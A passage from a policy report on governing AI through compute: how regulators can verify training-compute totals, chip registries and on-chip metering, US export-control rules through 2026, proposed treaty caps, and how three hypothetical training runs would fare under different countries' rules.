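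Companies that train on their own chips are harder to see. Xiamen's customer records cover organisations that rent capacity, and MIIT's interconnection plan covers "public" computing resources. Developers large enough to own their data centres are the most likely to train a frontier model, but they may not appear in either as users.

Officials also have to trust the data centres. Each report to Xiamen carries a digital signature, which shows who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the figures are true. The Xiamen specification's definition of GPU "usage rate" can also mislead. It means the share of GPUs a data centre has rented out, so a centre that has rented out half its chips reports 50% even if the customers leave them idle. The hourly readings are a better measure of activity, but an operator whose subsidy depends on high use has a reason to exaggerate. Officials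 could check the readings against the contracts and the centre's electricity bills.

### Checking a developer's total

Threshold laws have the same weakness. Ansari points out that the European Union, Biden's executive order and the UK's voluntary scheme all relied on compute figures from developers and had no independent technical means of verifying them. In the American states, a developer may never disclose the figure, because the report it publishes on release doesn't have to include it.

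A regulator with access to a company's records can compare two estimates. Imagine a developer that reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Its model has 100 billion parameters, all active for every token, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The company also has a bill for 8,000 H100s for 35 days, or 6.7 million GPU-hours. At a rated speed of 10^15 operations per second, those chips could have performed at most

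8,000 × 10^15 × 35 × 86,400 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The regulator then has to multiply this maximum by the utilisation.

| Assumed utilisation | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8.5 × 10^24 | No |
| 38% | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| 43% | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

The model crosses the threshold at about 41% utilization. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B ranged from 38 to 43%, so an ordinary difference between two configurations of the same cluster can change the legal result. The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so the developer's report is acceptable either way if the developer made the estimate in good faith.

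It is more useful to run the calculation backwards and divide the reported total by the maximum, which gives a believable utilisation of 37%. If the bill had been for 12 million GPU-hours, the same reported total would imply only 21%, and the regulator could ask what the extra hours were used for. They might have gone on failed experiments and safety tests, which the European total excludes, or on reinforcement learning and synthetic data that the developer should have counted. The regulator would need a log of individual jobs to tell which.

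The two estimates are a check on each other only if they are independent. Developers usually calculate utilisation as the operations implied by the model's size and data, divided by the chips' maximum. A regulator who multiplies that utilisation by the maximum therefore gets the 6ND figure back. A better source for utilisation would be the chips' own counters, or a short test of the developer's training software on a few dozen chips. A small test tends to show higher utilisation than a run on thousands of chips, so its result is best treated as an upper limit.

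The 6ND estimate also depends on what the developer discloses. Anyone can count the parameters in an open model's published file, but the file doesn't record how many training tokens the developer used. In the example above, two trillion unreported tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

Researchers have proposed a stricter test, called proof of learning. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training and records which data it used in between. An inspector then picks a stretch of the training, repeats it, and checks whether the resulting parameters match the saved ones. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, repeating a thousandth of the work would take 1,000 H100s about seven hours. The method can show that the recorded training happened, but it can't rule out further, unrecorded training. Ansari classes it as needing more research.

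For closed models, outsiders don't know either of the numbers the formula needs. No independent estimate of training compute has turned up for any closed frontier model released in 2026. An outsider may know how many chips a company owns, but that gives only a very loose upper limit on training compute. A company with 100,000 H100s could perform 1.6 × 10^27 operations in six months at full rated speed, but the model it released at the end might have used a small fraction of that. Regulators with a legal right to the company's records are therefore by far the best placed outsiders to check the total.

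### Linking chips to models

Several measures could connect a record of chips with a record of models. Ansari rates how ready each is on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

| Measure | What officials would learn | Legal status | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large clusters | Who has enough chips for a frontier run | Part of Biden's order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Deployable, using records that cloud companies already keep |
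| Identity checks by cloud companies | Who rents large amounts of computing power | Same order, for foreign customers | Near-term |
| Registration of data centres or chips | Where the capacity is and who owns it | A condition of joining China's regional nodes; a global chip registry is only a proposal | Near-term for a chip registry |
| Location checks on chips | Whether a chip is where its owner claims | Proposal | Near-term for software versions |
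| Metering on chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Proposal | Needs research and development |
| Proof of the job from secure hardware | Which software ran, or which rules it followed | Proposal | Needs research and development |

Biden's order required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second between machines. That is about 100,000 H100s at their rated 16-bit speed. A cluster half that size would not have had to be reported, though it could reach the American training threshold of 10^26 operations in 58 days. The developer would still have had to report that training run under a separate rule in the order.

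Officials could have used the two rules together to spot a missing report, because they would have known to question any company that owned a very large cluster but never reported a training run. Cluster reporting becomes less effective when a developer spreads training over many sites. Ansari thinks the order proved that such reporting is administratively workable, but this overstates the evidence, because the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have made reporting routine.

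**Identity checks.** Cloud companies could verify the identity of anyone renting a large number of chips, as banks must do with their customers. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring such checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The checks probably never became binding under the order, although Ansari describes it as having imposed them.

A cloud company can easily check its own customers, but a customer who divides the work among several companies or countries is harder to check. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that cloud companies count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, so a warning at 10% would come at 700,000 chip-hours. A firm that runs a popular chatbot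 on 1,000 chips reaches that number in a month without training anything. The cloud company would therefore have to follow each warning by asking the customer about the job, which starts to intrude on the customer.

In Europe, this kind of check could work without a new law if developers cooperated. A company that notified the European Commission of a model at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP should have used about 16 million GPU-hours, and its cloud bills would show whether it did. The Commission can demand information from the developer, but its power to demand the same records from the cloud company is less clear.

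**Registration.** China's regional nodes register only the resources of suppliers that apply to join. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, which would include private clusters because it would track the hardware. Such a registry could show that a company had bought 50,000 chips, and would show a change of owner if both parties reported it, but it would not show how anyone used the chips. Electricity meters can help find large unregistered sites, but they can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would give a false alarm.

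### Mechanisms on the chip

Location checks are the most advanced of the chip proposals. A server at a known location sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that a few dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies. Officials would still need other records to know what the chip was doing.

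Metering would get much closer to what a threshold law needs. The H100 has counters that track its operations, and a regulator could in principle add up the readings from every chip in a training run. But Nvidia built the counters to help engineers find faults, and someone who controls the chip's low-level software may be able to interfere with them. The counters are probably good enough to check a cooperative company's arithmetic, but not to catch a company determined to cheat.

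Engineers have proposed two sturdier designs. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which uses up an allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The second design is easier to protect but might slow the chip down, and nobody has published figures on how much. The same hardware could control a chip's use as well as measure it, by disabling the chip when its licence expired.

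Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If manufacturers began development at the end of 2026, regulators could start relying on such meters sometime between about 2032 and 2034. A meter would count inference and training together unless it also recorded the type of job.

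Secure hardware may eventually fill that gap by producing a signed statement about the software that ran, without revealing the model or its data. Nvidia sells a version of this for cloud customers who don't want the data-centre operator to see their work. The implementations Ansari reviewed did not support jobs spread over several GPUs, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Similar protections on ordinary processors have repeatedly had security flaws.

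### Secrets, users and stored data

More monitoring would make the figures easier to check, but it would also create records that companies have good reason to keep secret. Even a compute total can be revealing. A rival who learns that a model used 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and has 200 billion parameters can divide the first number by six times the second to estimate that it was trained on about 19 trillion tokens. Xiamen's format reveals much more, because the platform receives prices, contracts and hourly load. Someone with access could see when a company started a big project and what it paid.

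China's node plan also creates a possible conflict of interest. It lists node operators among the firms that may resell computing power, so an operator could be handling information about its competitors. The plan reduces this risk by having the regional telecom regulators build the monitoring and identifier systems, while companies build the parts that find and sell capacity. But it doesn't specify who has access to each system, so it's unclear whether this keeps commercial data away from the operators.

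How much privacy users lose depends mostly on how small a customer the system records. The American cluster rule would have affected a few very large companies. Xiamen's format has no minimum size, so a one-person firm that rents a single chip appears by name, with its registration number and hours of activity. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such schemes, because including it adds a lot of surveillance for little safety benefit. Regulators looking for frontier training would miss almost nothing by leaving it out, since a customer with 100 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A city that wants to manage its computing market has more reason to record small customers, but it could still replace their names with totals by industry.

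Monitoring inference would be more intrusive, because users' requests can include medical questions or political opinions. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari considers the law on such monitoring much less developed than the technology.

Collected data can also leak. A national register of AI chips, with their locations and load, would help a thief, a foreign intelligence service or a saboteur choose targets. The Xiamen specification requires data centres to encrypt their reports, recommends that each request expire after five minutes, and calls for changing the encryption keys regularly. These precautions protect the data on the way to the city, but the document has no rules on how long the city keeps the data or which officials can read them.

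Regulators can reduce the damage by collecting less. To check a total against the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission needs chip-hours, chip type, a job log and an independent figure for utilisation for one model over a few months, not a permanent feed from every data centre in Europe. But such a request starts with a known developer, so the Commission can't use it to find a company that trained a large model and never reported it.

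## Can control over who gets computing power serve safety?

Officials who check a developer's records learn only about training runs that someone already has the chips to carry out. A government that controls the supply of chips can act earlier, by refusing them to people it distrusts or by attaching conditions. Most allocation schemes, however, exist to build up industry and research. The United States has gone furthest in using access to chips to reduce danger, through its export controls, though it aimed them mainly at hostile governments, terrorists and thieves.

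### Quotas by country

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule combined an allocation scheme with a compute threshold. It capped how many advanced chips most countries could import, and it required companies to get a licence before exporting the parameters of certain models trained with compute above the threshold.

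CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes three groups of countries.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea | No quota |
| Most other countries | India, Singapore, Poland, Switzerland | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under an American arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Refusal in nearly all cases |

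BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 16,000, or 15,830 by CSIS's more exact conversion. The law firm Perkins Coie gives the quota as 790 million TPP per country:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900 H100s

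A country could double its quota through an agreement with the American government. The quota was measured in computing performance, so newer chips used it up faster. According to CSIS's figures, the same quota covered about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of its GB300s.

CSIS describes the objective as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10^26 operations. The quota alone could not guarantee that, because 50,000 H100s in one cluster, at 40% utilisation, reach 10^26 operations in 58 days. But few countries would have used all their imported chips to train one model, and the leading companies were planning far larger clusters.

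The exceptions were generous too. Under *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, an official notice to exporters, a single user could buy 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. CSIS explains that these purchases did not count towards the quota. Although one such buyer would need nearly five years to reach 10^26 operations, thirty of them could have doubled a country's supply in a year.

Companies in the middle group could also apply to build much larger data centres, with up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. In return, they had to make security commitments that officials could verify and promise not to use the chips for human rights violations such as mass surveillance (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

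American and allied cloud companies could get a single approval for data centres almost anywhere. Under the limits listed in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), an American company had to keep at least 50% of its controlled chips in the United States, and at least 75% in the United States and allied countries together. It could put no more than 7% in any one other country, so it needed at least four of those countries to place the remaining 25%. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to exceed the 7% limit.

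The compute threshold applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Exporting the parameters of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more required a licence for many destinations. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Closed models less powerful than the best open model were exempt, so more of them would have become exempt as open models improved, without anyone amending the rule.

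### What the framework was for

In its published rule, BIS first cited the risk that foreign states and criminals might use advanced models to develop weapons, attack computer networks or watch their citizens. BIS also wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. Its third aim was closer to what the threshold laws mean by safety. BIS argued that slower diffusion would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the most advanced models and the largest chip clusters spread around the world.

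That is a reasonable argument for delay. If a new model turns out to help people make pathogens, it is easier to respond while five well-guarded companies have such models than when fifty do. However, the security conditions that CSIS describes dealt with theft and smuggling. They covered staff vetting, chip transport and disposal, and limits on how fast anyone could copy data out. The large cloud companies also had to notify the authorities when someone trained an advanced model. A company could meet all of these conditions and still have a model that was dangerous when the company itself used it.

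The country groups did not correspond to differences in safety law either. Poland and Germany both apply the EU AI Act, yet Poland had a quota and Germany did not. CSIS suggests that the American government looked at how well a country enforced controls on re-exports.

Companies disagreed about the rules, largely in line with their interests. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the rules "unprecedented and misguided" and denied that they would improve security, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, strongly supported the rules in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), mainly as a way to limit China's access to computing power and curb smuggling.

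### Licences and deals since May 2025

None of this took effect. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration meant to replace the rule with something simpler. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS then announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to start on 15 May, so nobody knows whether quotas would have slowed the spread of dangerous models or whether buyers would have evaded them.

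The new administration wanted to sell more. A July 2025 order (White House, 2025) created a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology. Deals with particular countries and companies replaced quotas. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each company could buy over two and a half times what the basic quota would have allowed its whole country, although under Biden's rule it could have applied for more.

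In January 2026 BIS also opened a route for sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to export chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders. Its shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the data centre must "manage and limit" the computing it rents out, including for training. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to check that the chips match their specifications, but these tests do not cover the models trained on the chips.

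The 50% limit protects American buyers from shortages and has little to do with danger. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, it could seek licences to export 500,000 to China. At 40% utilisation, those chips would together perform 10^26 operations in under six days.

The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, applies to renting advanced chips. A Chinese company that could not import these chips might still use them in a data centre in a third country, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the earlier law on this as unsettled. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this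 equals about 750 H100s. A cluster of that size would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers far more than frontier training.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work. A Chinese firm could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies, but the sites might be counted together if the firm used all the chips for one training run. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre refuses to provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, so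 someone also has to establish what the customer is running.

A US rule now requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report monthly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the requirement also covers the United Arab Emirates, except for deals between approved parties. The same rule formally rescinded Biden's framework and removed the control on model parameters. American export law therefore still limits who can get chips, but no longer includes the control that depended on training compute.

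The new rule may not last either. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that export law did not cover sales of computing capacity, and that BIS had backed a bill to give it authority over them. BIS also described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027.

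### Conditions on public computing time

Governments that allocate computing time domestically usually attach conditions that protect public money, such as India's ban on resale. EuroHPC requires companies to publish their results, which lets other scientists check them but would reduce safety if the results showed how to remove a model's safeguards.

Some schemes come closer to serving safety. Assessors for the UK's Innovator route considered ethics as well as research merit, and ethics could include anything from patients' privacy to weapons. The American pilot opened in January 2024 with a first call for research on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The UK promised its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, priority access to the AI Research Resource. Reserving computing time this way helps people study AI's dangers, but it doesn't impose safety duties on other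 users.

| Source of the chips | Term of access | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's framework, large data centres | Secure sites; no use that violates human rights | Theft, smuggling, mass surveillance |
| H200 sales to China | Screened customers; no forbidden military use; tested chips | Military use, false specifications |
| November 2026 rule | Checks on who owns each customer | Chinese companies renting abroad |
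| UK Innovator route | Review of ethics and research merit | Depends on the assessors |
| IndiaAI Mission | No resale | Misuse of the subsidy |

Full safety testing would be excessive for most publicly supported projects. A British Gateway award, for example, is only enough to adapt a small model. But Sarvam's allocation in India could produce a model above the European threshold. India could have required tests for weapons and hacking skills before releasing the last computing hours. These tests would have cost little compared with the computing itself.

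In biology, a project's risk depends more on its subject than on the size of its computing award. The largest open British award would be enough to train a protein model like ESM3, which falls outside every threshold law now in force. But a panel reading the application could ask which viruses are in the training data. If the panel rejected the application, the applicant could still rent the chips commercially for about $1 million, so a rejection would stop a university group more easily than a company.

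### China's filing system

China has a large scheme for allocating computing power and an extensive system of AI safety rules, but it runs them separately. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a provider must assess the security of its generative AI service and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if the service is open to the public and could shape opinion or mobilise people. The national standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, including incitement to subversion, discrimination, and breaches of privacy and trade secrets. Global Times reports that 748 services had completed the filing procedure by the end of 2025, 446 of them during that year.

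The filing duty depends on a service's audience. A small company with a chatbot built on somebody else's model may have to file, while a laboratory that trains an enormous model for its own research does not. China can therefore have far more filings than there are models worldwide above the European threshold. The filing system checks the content a service provides to the public, whereas the European and American threshold laws focus more on weapons, hacking and loss of control.

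Chinese leaders have also started to plan for AI emergencies. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reports that the October 2026 guidelines on "new quality productive forces" call for regulation that allows an early response to such emergencies, as well as for more data centres. As reported, the instruction is general and sets no threshold.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists a draft Chinese AI law among the texts that use training compute to trigger extra scrutiny. But a draft creates no legal duties, and China's filing rules don't use a compute test. China could fairly easily connect its filing system to its system for allocating computing power, because cities such as Xiamen already collect the registration number of every customer that rents chips. Officials could compare the heaviest users with the list of filed services and ask those that hadn't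 filed what they were training.

### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes that a company get large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight. At first it would notify its government before a very large training run. Later it would have to argue that the run was acceptably safe and report how it used its data centres. Eventually it would need approval both to train and to release a model.

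He extends the idea to countries. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify each country's rules. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. The parties would begin with a registry of chips, then add random audits and, later, security features on the chips.

This would correct a weakness of the American quotas, since Poland and Germany would have the same access if they had the same rules. It would also give governments a reason to join. Belfield argues that it is workable because several steps in producing AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

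The leverage comes from control over future chips, so a country that joined, imported 100,000 chips and then dismissed its inspectors would keep those chips and fall behind only gradually as better ones appeared elsewhere. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs. He accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make the case much weaker. Four months after he wrote, DeepSeek's R1 came close to the leading models with less compute than the European threshold.

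### Treaty caps from 10^24 to 10^27

Other researchers want to forbid large training runs altogether. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips, tracking of every chip and its user, and controls on production and exports. The paper favours a compute limit over capability tests because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. One of its authors works for the campaign group PauseAI.

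*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this plan with seven others. Four of the eight plans specify a limit: the Pause Button and the proposals by Aaron Scher and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Forbids training above | Licences or monitors training above | Forbids clusters faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – |
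| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s |

These caps would have very different effects. A cap of 10^24 operations would ban training another model with as much compute as Qwen3-8B, which runs on a good home computer. A cap of 10^25 would have allowed DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama 3.1 405B. Only two publicly available models had passed 10^26 by April 2025, so a cap of 10^27 left room for another generation. But the speed limits may matter more than the caps. The largest legal cluster would need about eight years to perform 10^27 operations under Miotti and colleagues' limit, compared with 290 days under Aguirre's.

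The caps probably differ partly because the plans aim to stop different models. A cap at 10^27 prevents models well beyond those of 2025, while a cap at 10^24 would halt the training of models like them. The lower cap also leaves room for training methods to improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a cap has to fall from 10^27 to 10^24 in a little over six years to hold capability steady. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. Scher and colleagues have a separate cap of 10^23 on further training of existing models, which would otherwise be an easy way around the main cap.

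Lower caps are harder to enforce because smaller data centres can exceed them. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually detect a site with 10,000 H100s by its unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 looks like many hospitals or hotels from above, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The table shows how long hidden clusters of these sizes would take to reach each cap at 40% utilisation.

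| Hidden H100s | Power needed | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |

A treaty with the 10^27 cap could tolerate a few undiscovered sites. With a cap of 10^24, inspectors would have to find clusters of a thousand chips or fewer, and Koopmanschap and Barten doubt they could. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single open study, so intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes nobody deliberately hides a site. They think about a million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips have no traceable owner.

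Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that new chips could still be tracked at lower thresholds, because so few factories can make them. If a treaty were signed early, there would therefore be fewer untracked chips to find. They concede that the political will does not yet exist. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export advanced chips to China on national security grounds. A cap would be a much larger step because it would bind US companies too.

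### When the supplier is also the judge

A government that pays for a model wants it to succeed. India may take a stake in Sarvam, and the UK's Sovereign AI unit invests in start-ups while giving them computing time. Officials may hesitate to demand a test that could delay a launch, or to stop a project after announcing it. The pressure to go ahead is stronger when the government sees itself in a race, as BIS did when it cited American leadership as a reason for its January 2026 rule.

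The usual remedy is to give promotion and regulation to separate bodies. In 1974 the US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and created a separate regulator. A computing scheme could similarly let a research funder award computing hours and give a safety institute a veto over the largest projects. Belfield's proposed international agency would combine the two jobs, since he wants it to share the benefits of AI as well as monitor compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency also combines them, which was part of the bargain that persuaded countries to accept inspections.

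### What refused countries do instead

CSIS objects that denying customers computing power sends them elsewhere. Countries in the middle group could turn to China, or cooperate on chips and software good enough for most purposes. They could also rely on open models, which Biden's rule exempted, and China supplies the most of these. Any of these choices would reduce US influence over how they use AI. The loss to safety could be greater, because a supplier that attaches no conditions would replace one that did.

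But CSIS also judged that Huawei was at least one to two generations behind Nvidia and could not fill the gap soon. Supporters of controls need only a delay long enough to develop safeguards, and a few years would be valuable if the dangers are as near as they fear. China's experience partly supports both sides, since the chip shortage pushed it to pool its data centres and buy domestic hardware, but Chinese customers still find that hardware hard to use. Conditional access should lead to less substitution than refusal if buyers can meet the conditions.

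Buyers also have to trust the supplier to use its control only for safety. CSIS writes that ambitious countries resent depending on "Washington's goodwill", and that Poland and the Baltic states were bitter about being placed in the second group. American policy then changed three times in under two years, which makes promises of future access less convincing. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, so a dispute about chips can become a broader trade dispute.

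Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit such abuse, and an international body would limit it further. These safeguards would do little if one government could switch off chips that another had already bought. Three of the four proposals with caps include such an off switch, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would operate the controls and settle disputes.

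## How would the same training run fare under each approach?

Suppose three developers each plan to train a general-purpose language model in spring 2027. A start-up with little revenue will use 3 × 10^25 FLOP on publicly funded chips. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will use 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A small developer with better training methods expects to match the start-up's model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the compute. The table assumes H100s at 40% utilisation and Heim's price of $1.80 an hour.

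| Developer | GPU-hours | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, 3 × 10^25 | 21 million | 9,600 | $37.5 million |
| Large company, 3 × 10^26 | 208 million | 96,000 | $375 million |
| Efficient developer, 5 × 10^24 | 3.5 million | 1,600 | $6.3 million |

The comparison assumes that all three are based in China, the European Union, California, South Korea and India in turn, and release their models to the public there. In practice, companies also sell abroad. Their duties depend on where they sell, while public help usually depends on where they are based. A Californian start-up that sells in Europe therefore has European duties but usually can't use Europe's publicly funded chips.

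### Getting the chips

| Place | Start-up | Large company | Efficient developer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Vouchers and rented capacity, if one site has enough matching chips | Mostly its own data centres | Vouchers and a wider choice of sites | Cities for vouchers, data-centre owners for capacity |
| EU | Free hours, usually if it publishes its results | Perhaps paid time in a gigafactory | Same as the start-up | EuroHPC and member states |
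| California | Nothing from the state | Nothing | Perhaps hours from the federal pilot | Federal agencies |
| South Korea | Cheap state-owned chips, if it wins a competition | Too little to matter | Cheap state-owned chips, if it wins a competition | Science ministry |
| India | 40% of the bill | Probably not eligible | 40% of the bill | IndiaAI |

In China the start-up has to find 9,600 compatible chips in one place. The national platform could schedule 110,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025, which looks ample even for the American threshold:

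10^26 ÷ (1.1 × 10^20 × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 × 10^6 seconds, or 26 days

But that assumes the chips could act as one machine, and they can't. A single European gigafactory would have almost the same useful speed under one roof. With 100,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s each, it would pass the European threshold in

10^25 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, or 2.9 days

and finish the start-up's whole run in about nine. Until a gigafactory opens, the start-up would need all of JUPITER for 36 days, and EuroHPC is unlikely to give one company that much.

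The American pilot would have to give the start-up all its chips for nearly six months. South Korea's 13,000 chips, if they were no faster than H100s, would take 67 days to complete the start-up's training run and almost two years to complete the large company's.

India has already supported a project of about this size. At Sarvam's reported subsidy rate, the start-up would get roughly ₹1.15 billion ($13 million), while the efficient developer would get about $2 million for an equally capable model. A government that subsidises chip-hours pays the less efficient developer six times as much, whereas a threshold law gives developers a reason to use less compute.

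### What each developer owes

| Place | Start-up | Large company | Efficient developer | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessment and filing | Same | Same | When the service is for the public and could shape opinion | Internet regulator |
| EU | Notification and all systemic-risk duties | Same | Documentation and copyright policy; more if designated | Once it knows it will pass 10^25, or on designation | European Commission |
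| California | Nothing under SB 53 | Safety framework, release report, risk summaries, incident reports | Nothing under SB 53 | Mostly at release and afterwards | The developer, then the Attorney General |
| South Korea | No safety duties | Risk management, user protection, reports to the ministry | No safety duties | Above 10^26, if the final decree kept that figure | Science ministry |
| India | Terms of the subsidy, such as no resale | No compute-based duties | Terms of the subsidy | With the award | IndiaAI |

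If the European start-up settles its training plan on 1 March, it has to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training does not start until April. On 10,000 chips, the run would pass 10^25 operations at the end of April and finish in late June. By then the start-up should have been assessing risks for months.

The efficient developer could release its model on the same day without notifying anyone, and the systemic-risk duties would apply to it only if the Commission noticed the model and designated it. The start-up's model is equally capable, so the Commission has to justify treating the two differently. It might accept the start-up's rebuttal if neither model is near the frontier in 2027.

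The result could change if the efficient developer had started from someone else's open model. Suppose the original took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer spent its 5 × 10^24 on further training. That is a quarter of the original compute, below the Commission's one-third test, so the developer would not become the provider of a new systemic-risk model. If it could not determine or estimate the original total, the fallback figure of 3.3 × 10^24 would apply. Its training would exceed that figure, and it would have all the obligations of a systemic-risk provider. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Under that proposal, the model's total would be 2.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold but below the American one.

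California and South Korea's safety track exclude both the start-up and the efficient developer. China covers both because its filing rule does not depend on training compute.

The large company's position in California could change if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, any developer training above 10^26 operations would have to file transparency and incident reports. Only developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. A company that spent $375 million on this run and little on anything else would not need the audit, and might not need the framework either if the federal law displaced California's. A heavily funded laboratory with $80 million in revenue, which California counts as small, would have to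 do both.

### What compliance costs

Most published estimates of compliance costs come from people who support or oppose the laws. The most detailed is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter rules. The memo estimates costs under the European Parliament's draft rather than the final Act. The think tank considered that draft the most burdensome version under negotiation.

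The memo assumes that the developer of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP hires five extra people for three months at San Francisco salaries, and that the work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. It also assumes that outside evaluators charge $3,000 a day and that some models fail and need a second evaluation. Documentation and quality management add a flat €360,000. The total is about €0.8 million at 10^24 FLOP, €1 million at 10^25 and €1.4 million at 10^26.

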